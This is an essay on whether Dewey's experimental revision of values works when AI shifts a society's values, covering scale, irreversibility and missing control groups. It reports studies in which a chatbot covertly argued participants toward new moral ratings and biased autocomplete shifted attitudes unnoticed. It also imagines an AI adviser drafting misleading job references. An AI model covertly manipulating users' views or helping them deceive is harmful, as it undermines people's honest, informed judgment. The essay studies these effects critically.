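# Irreversibility and missing comparison cases as limits on experimental value revision when AI changes values

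## What does it mean to revise values by experiment, and what is the objection?

Experimentalism is the view that value judgments are hypotheses, which people test by living according to them and revise based on the results. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) gave the view its best-known form. He meant it for periods of rapid change, when customs formed under older conditions no longer fit. The spread of artificial intelligence may be such a period. People now ask AI systems how to word a letter, how to treat a difficult relative and when a lie is harmless, and the answers may shift what they consider good, right or important. AI-driven value change is any such shift that the use or presence of AI systems helps to cause. One objection to experimentalism is that it suits small, reversible changes, while a change in a whole society's values may be large and hard to reverse.

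Suppose most adults in a country use the same AI adviser to write letters, including job references. A manager has to write a reference for an employee who was often late and twice lost a client's papers. The adviser's draft leaves out these failings and suggests a mild denial in case the new employer asks about them. Nobody planned this, and no single letter matters much. Before the adviser arrived, most people thought it was wrong to vouch for someone in terms they knew were false. Eight years later, most people think it is decent, and perhaps even a small duty.

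That might be an improvement, since the old norm may have been harsher than necessary and some people make good use of a second chance. But it might also be a loss. If every recommendation letter is glowing, employers stop reading them and rely on family connections instead, which hurts the people the leniency seemed to help.

The obvious ways to find out whether things are better now all have problems. If researchers asked people, they would answer by the new standard, which the adviser helped to form. Comparing the country with itself eight years ago would not isolate the adviser's effect, because the labour market and the law have changed too. Managers who never used the adviser would be a poor comparison group, since they are few, probably unusual in other ways, and have been reading the adviser's letters all along. Even if the old norm did turn out to be better, it is hard to see who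 could bring it back, because a manager who writes one honest reference among a thousand glowing ones ruins the employee's chances.

The following terms distinguish these difficulties. A trial is a change that people make in order to learn from it, with a way to observe and act on its results. The spread of lenient references was not a trial in this sense. A comparison case, or control, is a person, group or society that did not undergo the change and shows what would probably have happened without it. Spillover is an effect of the change on intended comparison cases, which makes them unsuitable for comparison. Reversibility is how fully, easily and quickly people can undo a change and its effects. A shifted standard is a change that the trial itself causes in the values people use to judge its result.

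### Dewey's method, step by step

Dewey begins with the difference between liking a thing and judging it worth having. In *The Construction Of Good* (1929), a chapter of his book *The Quest for Certainty*, he contrasts the words "satisfying" and "satisfactory". Someone who calls a thing satisfying is reporting their own reaction, which leaves little to argue about. To call it satisfactory is to predict that it will go on serving, that it "will do". The lenient reference is satisfying because the manager escapes an unpleasant task and the employee gets the job. Whether it is satisfactory depends on what happens after the letter is sent, and then on what happens when there are many such letters.

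A value judgment resembles a scientific hypothesis because it contains a prediction that can turn out false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, such a judgment has this form: if someone acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and people would value them. In the entry's example, a woman who loves ice cream keeps getting stomach aches. She finds that lactose is the cause, weighs the bother of taking pills against a lactose-free brand, and chooses the brand. She then eats it and finds out whether she judged well.

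*The (Very Needed) Experimental Turn in Ethics* (Pueyo Ibanez, 2021) divides Dewey's account of inquiry into five stages. The first is an indeterminate situation, in which something is wrong but nobody can yet say what. In the country with the adviser, employers keep hiring people because of good letters and regretting it. Dewey places the trouble in the situation itself, not only in the minds of the people who feel it, so they can fix it only by changing something in the situation, not by changing how they feel.

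Next, people have to work out what the problem is. Dewey thinks they do this actively, by picking out some facts as relevant and connecting them. Pueyo Ibanez gives the example of trembling ground, a retreating sea and restless animals, which reveal a coming tsunami only to someone who connects them. Much moral disagreement occurs at this stage. Some will say that managers have started to lie, others that employers always relied too heavily on letters, and the two groups will look for different remedies.

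Next, people propose a hypothesis, for example that a reference may say nothing about failings but must never deny them. Before anyone acts on it, they work out what it would imply. Employers might learn to read silence as a bad sign, in which case the rule is harsher than it looks. Then some group, perhaps the firms in one trade, tries the rule, and people see whether the original problem goes away. They learn only then whether they had understood the problem correctly. If the problem persists, they may revise the rule or describe the problem differently.

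The Stanford entry mentions new regrets, complaints and disapproval as evidence. For example, an applicant who told the truth might complain about losing a job to someone with a false reference. Dewey does not take such reactions at face value, since some regrets only reflect an old habit that is fading slowly and some complaints are unreasonable, but he thinks people can test whether that is so. In a whole society, the public does the observing and revising. People use free speech to tell officeholders what their policies have done, and elections to punish those who do not respond.

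Two features of the method matter for the objection. The first is that ends are open to revision along with means. In another of the entry's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, her balance is poor, and she concludes that the lake is less attractive than she thought. Thinking about the means has changed her goal. So Dewey expects people's standards to change while they inquire, and such a change alone cannot count against a trial.

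Dewey's test of success also involves comparison. A value judgment passes if it solves the problem at hand better than the other solutions people have tried or imagined. Because imagined solutions count, Dewey does not require people to live through every alternative. But he adds that nobody knows the consequences of untried alternatives, so there may always be a better way of living that nobody has tested.

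The appeal of revising values by experiment is clearest in comparison with two positions Dewey wanted to avoid, which Pueyo Ibanez calls objectivism and subjectivism. Objectivism holds that values are eternal, that people know them by reason or revelation, and that experience can at most fall short of them. Subjectivism holds that whatever people enjoy is valuable because they enjoy it. An objectivist about honesty can condemn the lenient references without looking at their results, while a subjectivist has to approve of them as soon as people like them. Dewey objects in *The Construction Of Good* that eternal standards are too general to guide anyone until someone gives them specific content, which usually comes from an institution or dogma already in favour. Mere liking is no better a guide, because it gives people no reason to cultivate one taste rather than another.

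Both positions have counterparts in worries about AI. One worry is that developers could permanently build today's values into their systems, along with today's mistakes. The other is that values could go wherever the software happens to push them, with nobody judging the direction. Experimentalism is meant to let values change while keeping a check on how they change.

### How a technology changes values

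Philosophers of technology who build on Dewey have explained how a new technology can start this process. They distinguish three things that people ordinarily call "values": the immediate reaction to a situation, the judgment people reach after inquiry, and the general notion, such as privacy or justice, that people carry over from earlier cases and share to some extent. A new technology creates situations that the general notions don't readily resolve. People feel that something is wrong, the feeling conflicts with the general notion, and the conflict prompts an inquiry. On this account, technology changes values only indirectly, through how people interpret the situations it creates.

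Value changes vary in depth. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for a particular case without changing the general notion. When Google introduced Glass in 2013, spectacles with a camera and a connection to the cloud, it presented privacy as users' control over their own data. This did not help people sitting across from the wearer, who often could not tell whether the camera was running. They came to describe privacy in other terms, for instance as the courtesy by which strangers in public leave one another alone.

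In value adaptation, many such local reinterpretations add up and change the general notion of the value. The early internet rested on the idea of keeping everything for ever. But a teacher could be fired over an old photograph, and someone who had long since served a sentence could fail to find work because a search for their name brought up the crime. People began to ask for such material to be removed, some went to court, and in 2014, after about twenty years of active internet use, Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten". Value emergence goes further, because a new value forms when the existing ones do not resolve the problem. Sustainability is the standard example. German forestry had the term in 1713, but a general value took shape only in the twentieth century, after pesticides and industry had caused damage in one place after another. The types are not sharply separated. British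 law has let some old convictions lapse since 1974, so the right to be forgotten may be an older value applied to new circumstances.

The lenient references would count as value adaptation if the new reading of honesty carried over into other dealings. But the adviser differs from the other examples because it takes part in the thinking, supplying both the letter and the reason why the letter is all right. With glass, people were put in an awkward position and had to think their way out of it themselves. With the adviser, a manager who would once have hesitated may press "send" without ever being in an awkward position. Dewey's inquiry starts when a habit gets stuck, and a smooth enough adviser could change habits without their ever getting stuck.

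The adviser may also change along with its users. If the company trains the next version on letters that users accepted, the lenient norm returns to the system as evidence of what people want. In this feedback loop, AI systems learn from people, influence them, and then learn from the people they have influenced.

### New technology as a social experiment

Another line of work treats releasing a technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its social benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass met this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. After more than fifty years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste safely for up to 10,000 years still is.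 Surprises are likely however hard people try to predict a new technology's effects, so releasing an experimental technology is an experiment even if nobody calls it one, and the open question is whether people run it responsibly.

Van de Poel does not expect prediction to solve this, since a technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to know. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what it does, and improve it along the way. Besides Dewey, he credits Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom with the idea. Popper, a philosopher of science, argued against revolution and for piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their errors. Lindblom, a political scientist, argued that planners lack the information and capacity to plan a society as a whole, so they do best to "muddle through" in small steps, correcting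 as they go.

Popper's experiment is small because it affects few people, whereas Lindblom's step is small because it changes little at a time. The AI adviser could meet Lindblom's requirement but not Popper's if each version shifted opinion only slightly but reached nearly everyone in the country at once.

To say when such experiments are acceptable, van de Poel goes to the ethics of medical research. He takes three codes for experiments on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the United States' Common Rule), sorts their articles under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly, and translates the result into sixteen conditions for technology. Several concern the running of the experiment:

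- Someone monitors the data and the risks, with due care for privacy.
- Those responsible can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to.
- They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
- They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more from each step.
- They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, so that a society can still turn to other technologies.

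Another condition requires that harm be reversible or, if it is not, that the victims receive compensation. Van de Poel treats all sixteen conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and as a framework for argument rather than a checklist.

He writes about lock-in to a technology. Similarly, a set of values or beliefs is locked in when it is dominant and so entrenched that it persists even if there is good reason to revise it. One kind of lock-in can occur without the other. For example, the company could withdraw the adviser tomorrow, and managers might still write lenient references for a generation.

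None of the sixteen conditions requires a comparison case. Van de Poel is concerned with trial-and-error learning about an intervention already under way, which he distinguishes from scientific hypothesis testing. The demand for controls comes from another tradition he describes. In the American income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, researchers used random assignment or the nearest substitute where possible, so that they could measure the policy's effects against a control group. The social scientist Donald Campbell was a leading advocate of this approach. Much of the dispute over experimentalism is about which of these traditions sets the standard for learning about values.

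The conditions also assume that observers will recognize a harm when it occurs. That is a fair assumption for a chemical leak, but after a change in values, monitors may find no record of harm because people no longer regard what happened as harmful and so don't complain.

### The objection

Defenders of experimentalism admit part of the difficulty themselves. Pueyo Ibanez writes that moral problems depend on so many interlocking social conditions that inquirers can hardly isolate them or control the circumstances of study. Dewey regarded this as a practical obstacle and a spur to further work. In the case of AI the difficulty can grow into an argument against the method:

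1. People can reliably learn from a trial whether a new value is an improvement only if the trial is small, if they can undo it, and if comparison cases exist.
2. AI-driven value change may reach a whole society before anyone has tried it on a small part.
3. People may be unable to undo it, because the new values have become locked in.
4. It may leave no comparison cases, either because everyone has changed or because spillover has reached those who have not.
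5. A method that depends on learning from trials cannot safely guide a change from which people cannot reliably learn.

The conclusion is that experimentalism cannot safely guide society-wide value change driven by AI. It is qualified by "safely" because the premises are qualified by "may". The argument requires a risk serious enough that a careful society would not rely on finding out afterwards. It does not require that lock-in be certain or that AI make anybody's values worse.

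Keeping an experiment small limits the damage from a mistake, a comparison case shows that it was a mistake, and reversibility lets people act on the discovery. People might learn from a neighbouring country which never adopted the adviser that lenient references had been an error, but be unable to reverse the change. Without a comparison, they would not know whether to reverse it, even if they could.

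The claim that learning needs all three conditions is partly a claim about history. Societies may have learned something about their values from large, permanent changes that had no comparison case, and good examples of this would show that the claim is too strong. Examples of societies confidently drawing lessons that later comparisons overturned would support it. Dewey's statements also bear on the claim, because he said he had in mind a logic of method more than the kind of experiment done in laboratories.

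Experiments and usage data can help estimate the size of a change. Researchers can give a few hundred people an AI adviser and measure whether their moral judgments shift, and usage records can show how many people depend on a small number of systems. It is harder to establish that a small trial predicts the effects of a large change at all. For example, an inflated job reference can help an applicant when other references are honest, but it gives no advantage once every reference in the country is inflated. The effect of the norm depends on how many people follow it, and a small trial keeps that number low.

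Whether people could undo the change depends first on how long an AI system's influence lasts after they stop using it. Past shifts in values also provide evidence. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people seem to have given health and safety more weight relative to privacy and economic welfare, and later to have partly reversed that shift. Formal models of the feedback loop can show under which assumptions a population settles on one set of beliefs and stays there, but they cannot show whether real populations meet those assumptions.

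A comparison case requires a group that did not use the adviser, got it later, or used a different one. The group must resemble the users closely enough and must not have been affected indirectly by the adviser. Non-users in the same labour market probably would have been.

Even a small, reversible trial with a good control group needs someone to interpret its result, and that interpretation is less reliable if their standards have shifted. Researchers could ask people before the trial what they would count as failure, then ask again afterwards. A changed answer would be ambiguous, since people may have learned something or may only have got used to the new norm. Evidence about how they changed their minds would help distinguish the two.

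The last step of the argument would fail if people could restore the missing conditions. There are three main proposals for doing so. Pluralism means maintaining several communities, institutions or AI systems that hold or express different values, an idea with roots in John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living". A sandbox is a bounded setting, legal or simulated, in which people test a system under supervision before wider use. A staged rollout releases a system to different groups at different times, so that later groups can serve as comparison cases for earlier ones. If the adviser had come to half the country three years before the other half, there would at least have been some managers to compare with, provided the two halves did not hire from each other.

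## Can AI's effect on values be tested on a small scale?

If the firms in a single trade had tried the AI adviser for a year before anyone else got it, a mistake would have done the country little harm. Some employers would have hired badly, some honest applicants would have lost jobs they deserved, and everyone else would have carried on as before. A society can also run many small trials, which matters because most new ideas fail. Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, an essay on criminal justice research, notes that two-thirds of businesses fail within ten years and that only 3% of patents lead to a profit. A society is more likely to find a better norm for job references through fifty small trials than through a single change made everywhere at once.

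But a small trial may give the wrong answer about a large change, since the effect of lenient references depends on how many people write them. A larger trial is more realistic but loses the advantages of being small. Once the whole country uses the adviser, there is only one attempt, a mistake affects everyone, and the change can hardly be called a trial. Experimentalists therefore seem to face a dilemma, because a trial small enough to be safe may not show what happens at full scale.

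How much irreversibility and missing comparison cases matter depends on what people want to learn. Trials with a modest number of volunteers can show whether an AI system shifts an individual's judgment and how long the shift lasts, and researchers have now run several.

### What small trials have found

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgment directly. They showed 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong eight short scenes of bad but not shocking behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job poorly. For each scene, participants rated how immoral the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating without saying so. In the other four,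 it made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated all the scenes again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Only 26 of the 47 participants had any scene on which it argued for strictness.

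| What the chatbot did | Participants | Mean rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for, and they had not shifted back two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. The effect on participants' views about punishment was much less clear. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people did not reliably want less punishment for the offender, and when it argued for strictness, they wanted more only at the two-week follow-up.

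The sample was small, with an average age of about 23, and the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants. The trial is evidence of how a chatbot can affect moral judgments when someone sets it up to do so. Most assistants that people use every day have no such instructions, so their effects may well be weaker or more haphazard.

Another problem is that the chatbot nearly always argued for the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean would look just like persuasion. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nothing happens in between.

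Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the small-talk scenes according to their first rating. Over the few minutes of a round, ratings did not change significantly for either the high-rated or the low-rated small-talk scenes, but they did for the scenes the chatbot had argued about. So regression probably does not explain the immediate effect. The two-week result is less clear. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed down, but ratings for small-talk scenes that had started above 5 had also fallen by then (p = 0.005), which the researchers attributed to regression. The difference between the two groups may therefore have become much smaller. Teng and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would compare the total change from first rating to last in scenes that started at similar levels.

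Another weakness is that a chat about pets gives participants no reason to reconsider the scene about a manager and his relative. Five minutes of thinking about the scene, without any persuasion, might also have moderated extreme ratings. Both problems would have been much smaller if a coin flip had decided the direction of persuasion for each scene and some participants had discussed the scene with a neutral chatbot.

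Evidence from writing assistants comes closer to the case of the manager and the reference letter. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI system offered biased suggestions for completing their text. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most had not noticed the influence. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. The likely reason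 is that people who accept a suggestion, much like a manager who signs the adviser's letter, have in effect written the opinion themselves, and writing an opinion can lead people to hold it.

AI can also influence attitudes without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI-written summary ended up closer to its stance than those who saw none.

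The larger studies suggest that these effects mostly fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI systems about 707 political issues. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI system got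 people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate.

The Hong Kong trial's two-week interval is early on such a curve. If shifts in moral judgment fade at the same rate as shifts in policy views, a shift that lasts two weeks could be mostly gone within a year. But these figures describe what remains of the effect of a single conversation, and someone who consults an adviser every day is influenced again before the last effect has worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

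Much of this movement may be a change in beliefs about facts rather than in values. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that recasting the issue in terms of people's moral values worked worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Someone who hears twenty new claims about the cost of a policy may change their mind about the policy without changing any of their values. Changed ratings also don't reliably predict conduct. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which one information-heavy strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Survey ratings therefore fall well short of the experimental test Dewey wanted,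 in which people live according to a value.

### Small shifts in large populations

Many of the measured effects are small. In the three studies in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, AI-written messages moved people's support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. A shift that is trivial in one person can still matter a good deal across a population.

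Suppose people's tolerance of a false job reference follows a normal distribution, and only those more than one standard deviation above the average find such a reference acceptable. That is 15.9% of people. If the adviser raises everyone's tolerance by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 0.9 standard deviations above the new average, and 18.4% of people are past it. The increase is about 2.5 percentage points, or 25 million people in every billion. In general, if the threshold is c standard deviations above the original average and everyone shifts by s, the share who accept the practice is 1 − Φ(c − s), where Φ gives the share of a normal population below a given point. The proportional change is larger for rarer views. With the threshold at two standard deviations, the same shift raises acceptance from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

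The result depends on everyone moving in the same direction. If half the population shifted up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1, acceptance would rise only from 15.9% to 16.0%, or roughly 1.2 million people per billion. Ordinary advice from friends and colleagues is perhaps more like this, because advisers disagree and their influences largely cancel. A single AI system can favor the same view in millions of conversations at once. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. A uniform shift of 0.1 among 900 million people would move about 23 million of them past the bar.

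Nobody knows whether the real shift is close to 0.1. If views on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 1.9 points that remained after ten months would be a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations, so the figure is not absurd. But those AI systems were trying to persuade people, and many ChatGPT users never ask it anything with a moral side. An assistant that mostly agrees with its users would also push them further in the directions they already leaned, rather than shift everyone the same way.

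The calculation does affect how large a trial needs to be. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the usual significance level. For a shift of 0.1, that means 1,600 people per group. With 50 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of more than half a standard deviation. A trial can therefore be too small to detect the effects that would matter across a society, and a null result from such a trial should not reassure us. This part of the dilemma is fairly easy to solve, because 3,200 people are a tiny part of almost any country and the British experiments recruited more than twenty times as many.

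A larger sample does not help with the other part. The calculation adds up individuals as if they did not affect one another, and so does a trial in which strangers each talk to a chatbot alone.

### Why effects change with scale

The political theorists Jon Elster and Robert Goodin used this problem to argue against incrementalism, the practice of reforming society in small steps and judging each step by its results. Before changing a whole society, reformers need to know the global, long-term and net effect, but a small trial shows only local, short-term and partial effects. A reform can do good in a trial and harm overall, or the reverse.

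In the reference letter example, suppose a share p of all letters is inflated. An inflated letter gives an applicant an advantage of b(1 − p), which shrinks as more rivals have one too. Every applicant also loses cp, because employers trust letters less. An applicant with an inflated letter therefore gains b(1 − p) − cp overall. If 1% of letters are inflated, as in a small trial, this is very nearly b. If all letters are inflated, it is −c. However many applicants the researchers studied, they would measure the benefit accurately and miss the harm, because the harm barely exists until the practice spreads.

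Small trials can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that lenient letters have become normal and one firm returns to frank ones. Its former employees lose out to people with glowing references, so frankness looks cruel. If every firm wrote frankly, mentioning someone's lateness would do little damage, since most letters would mention some fault. A society that relied on small trials might therefore adopt a bad norm and then reject the better one, with good evidence for each decision.

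A trial can also be too short to show the full effect. Lenient letters work at first because employers still trust letters after years of reading honest ones, and a one-year trial would end before that trust ran out. A trial measures only the outcomes its designers thought of, such as whether people with a poor record find work. It would miss the part of the net effect that occurs elsewhere, such as firms going back to hiring their managers' relatives.

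*Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) explains more generally why reforms behave like this. Institutions interact, so the effect of two changes together is not the sum of their separate effects. Barrett calls this combinatorial complexity. In his example, opening a country's borders might improve justice, and so might generous welfare programmes, but doing both could overload the programmes until they fail. He also describes transitional complexity, where one change makes later changes harder because it provokes a backlash or creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Both kinds apply to the adviser. Lenient letters might do no harm while people read them, but great harm once employers use software that discards every application without a glowing reference. Separate trials of the adviser and the software could therefore each come out well even if using both would do harm.

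Some experimental evidence suggests that AI's influence depends on its surroundings in this way. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. The conversations corrected the misconceptions, but a short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%. Trials run while people think of AI as neutral may therefore overstate its influence after it has become a partisan issue, and wide use could help make it one. Effects may grow or shrink with scale, and a small trial gives little indication of which to expect.

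Barrett still favours experimenting. He thinks the same complexity defeats the main alternative, which is to work out the ideal society in theory and steer towards it. He recommends institutions that improve by trying many solutions, keeping those that succeed, dropping those that fail and learning from both. This is close to Dewey's view, and it weakens the objection to experimentalism somewhat, because if trials are a poor guide to large changes, untested predictions are probably a worse one. But Barrett's recommendation assumes that a society can still drop what fails, and the objection is that with AI it may not be able to.

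Research on criminal justice gives some idea of how much can be learned from small trials in practice. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, reviews more than fifty years of randomized trials in American criminal justice, on programmes ranging from job training to boot camps. Most found little or no lasting effect, and programmes that succeeded in one place usually failed in the next. For example, Project HOPE in Hawaii gave people on probation a short but certain punishment, such as a day in jail, as soon as they failed a drug test. The first trial found large reductions in drug use and time spent behind bars, but later trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement. In Chicago, a course that taught teenagers to slow down before reacting cut arrests for violent crime in its early years but had almost no effect later, perhaps because the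 programme could not find enough good counsellors as it grew.

Stevenson restates this finding more abstractly, saying that social life is full of "stabilizers", forces that return people to the path they were already on. She compares this to pushing an orange up the side of a bowl and letting go. Small pushes rarely set off large and lasting change. Larger reforms might do more, but she argues that nobody can pilot a systemic reform before scaling it up, so predictions about it rest on contested theories.

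If AI's effect on opinions fades in a small trial, that is weak evidence that it would fade at full scale. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured seems to fit Stevenson's argument about stabilizers. After one conversation with a chatbot, people return to the same friends, colleagues and newspapers, and their opinions drift back. But in a small trial, the stabilizers include everyone outside the trial. If the friends, colleagues and journalists all use the same AI adviser, they may no longer pull anyone back, and they may even pull the other way. Stevenson's claim is also mainly about interventions of limited scope, such as a training course, and may not apply to a product that people consult every day for years.

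According to the essay in Vital City, which replies to Stevenson, it is true that most interventions do little, but no one should have expected a single trial to transform society. If change is hard, trials should find modest results, and such results suggest that the research is honest. Some programmes do help, including extra policing of crime hot spots, repairs to vacant lots and summer jobs for teenagers, and small gains can compound over time. The essay's other point is that randomized trials need not supply all the evidence. A small trial can justify a larger programme, which researchers then study as it reaches different communities at different times.

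This is a good but incomplete answer to the dilemma. Each stage only has to reveal enough to decide whether the next is worth the risk, so the first small trial doesn't have to predict the final result. If the adviser in the letters example went from 1% of firms to 10% and then to a quarter, the harm c would begin to appear well before everyone was affected. But another worry about AI-driven value change is that small shifts could compound. Each could pass inspection, and together they could still add up to a change that people would have rejected if they had seen it whole.

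Learning in stages also takes time. Stevenson notes that at least 160 programmes had adopted the Hawaiian approach within a few years, and the trials at other sites produced disappointing results only after it had become popular. It spread this quickly even though courts and probation offices tend to change slowly. A software company can give every customer a new version of its adviser in an afternoon, so if researchers need ten months to find out whether an effect lasts, they may be reporting on a version that the company has already replaced.

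## Why are comparison cases missing, and what can be learned without them?

Even if the company agreed to leave the adviser unchanged for as long as researchers needed, the researchers would still have to work out what managers would think about references today if the adviser had never existed. The causal effect of a change is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If 70% of people in the country approve of lenient references, and 55% would have approved without the adviser, its effect is 15 percentage points. A survey can measure the 70%, but researchers have to estimate the 55% from other evidence because there is no version of the country without the adviser to survey.

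The country's own past is a poor comparison, as before. If 40% approved eight years ago, approval has risen by 30 points, but in this example half of that rise would have happened anyway. People who never used the adviser would be a good comparison group if chance had decided who used it, because users and non-users would then have been alike on average at the start. Even then, the comparison would work only if one person's use had no effect on anyone else. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) credits the statistician Donald Rubin with formally stating this assumption, and says that social networks and marketplaces constantly violate it. Norms about job references spread through both, so one person's use of the adviser can affect people who never used it.

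### Mill's objection and Campbell's programme

John Stuart Mill recommended "experiments in living", but he did not think that anyone could discover the causes of social facts by experiment. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he considers how to test whether protective tariffs make a nation rich. The best test would compare two nations alike in everything except their tariffs. Mill calls the idea of finding such a pair "manifestly absurd" and argues that it could not exist even in principle, because laws have causes, such as a nation's position, interests and opinions, so nations with different tariffs must also differ in other ways.

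The same argument applies to AI. If one country bans the adviser and its neighbour does not, the two probably already had different views about honesty, privacy or foreign companies. Those differences might have made their norms diverge even if neither country had the adviser.

Mill also rejects the weaker methods. Comparing a rich protectionist nation with several poorer free-trading ones, each of which shares some of its advantages, is inconclusive because the rich nation may have more advantages in total. Looking for what all rich nations have in common fails because wealth has many causes, and one that matters in one nation can be absent in another. Subtracting the effects of all the other causes and crediting the tariff with the remainder requires already knowing those effects. Even if people could set up experiments at will, Mill thinks circumstances would change before the results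 came in. He concludes that social science has to reason from the laws of individual human nature and use experience as a check.

Mill wrote long before experimenters routinely assigned treatments at random. Random assignment removes the problem he saw in the causes of laws, because a coin flip doesn't depend on a nation's opinions or interests. If a coin decides which of 200 towns get the adviser, the many other differences between towns tend to balance out across the two groups, but a coin flip between two countries does little to balance their differences.

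Donald Campbell, who advocated controlled policy trials, built a political programme on this possibility. His *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written in 1971, describes a society that vigorously tries out solutions to its problems, evaluates them bluntly, and abandons those that fail. It is decentralised, so different authorities try different reforms and check the ones they borrow. When a programme has too few places, a lottery decides who gets one, and those who miss out form a control group.

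Campbell recommends an interrupted time series for a policy that reaches everyone at once. Researchers take a long run of measurements from before and after the policy and look for an abrupt change when it began. The evidence is stronger if a similar state without the policy shows no such change. The method works only if someone was already collecting the measurements and the policy began abruptly.

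Campbell accepts that this will not always work. He says it would be wrong to permit only innovations that experiments can evaluate, and mentions that American schools adopted the "new math" without experimental evidence because the new syllabus had made the existing tests irrelevant. He also expects official records to change in quality once officials know that decisions depend on them. But he assumes that a public authority decides when a policy starts and who gets it first. With an AI product, a company usually decides this, and it has little commercial reason to delay release in half a country to create a control group.

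### How AI removes comparison cases

Comparison cases are missing partly because AI spreads so quickly. Most large changes in the past reached some places years before others, which gave historians unplanned comparisons. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release, according to Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*.

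Italy provided a rare exception when it blocked ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian users' output dropped sizably after the ban but soon recovered because people found ways around the block. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the share of web searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy that week. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that the ban therefore appears to matter less than it did, because the supposedly banned group includes people who still have access. These studies also measured work, which can suffer within days of losing a tool, but a ban of a few weeks would reveal very little about values that had formed over years.

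Where both users and non-users exist, people have usually chosen which group to join. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, the patients who took up a chatbot were disproportionately young, male and employed. Researchers can adjust for such traits, but Campbell argues that these adjustments regularly fall short because the recorded traits measure the real differences imperfectly. His main example is an evaluation of Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children, which compared former pupils with other children and adjusted for differences in background. Since the other children were already better off, the remaining gap would have made Head Start look harmful even if it had no effect. Campbell thought the study was worse than no study at all, though its defenders disagreed.

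A survey about the adviser would have the same problem. It could record each manager's age and trade, but it couldn't easily measure how comfortable they already were with kind lies, and the managers who were comfortable with them may well have adopted the adviser first.

Campbell suggests inviting people at random as a partial remedy. In one of his examples, a researcher offered a lawyer to a random sample of arrested juveniles, and 60% accepted. Comparing everyone invited with everyone uninvited avoids the self-selection that comes from counting only those who accepted, but it understates the effect on them. If the offer helps those who accept by 10 points, the difference between the two groups is only 6 points.

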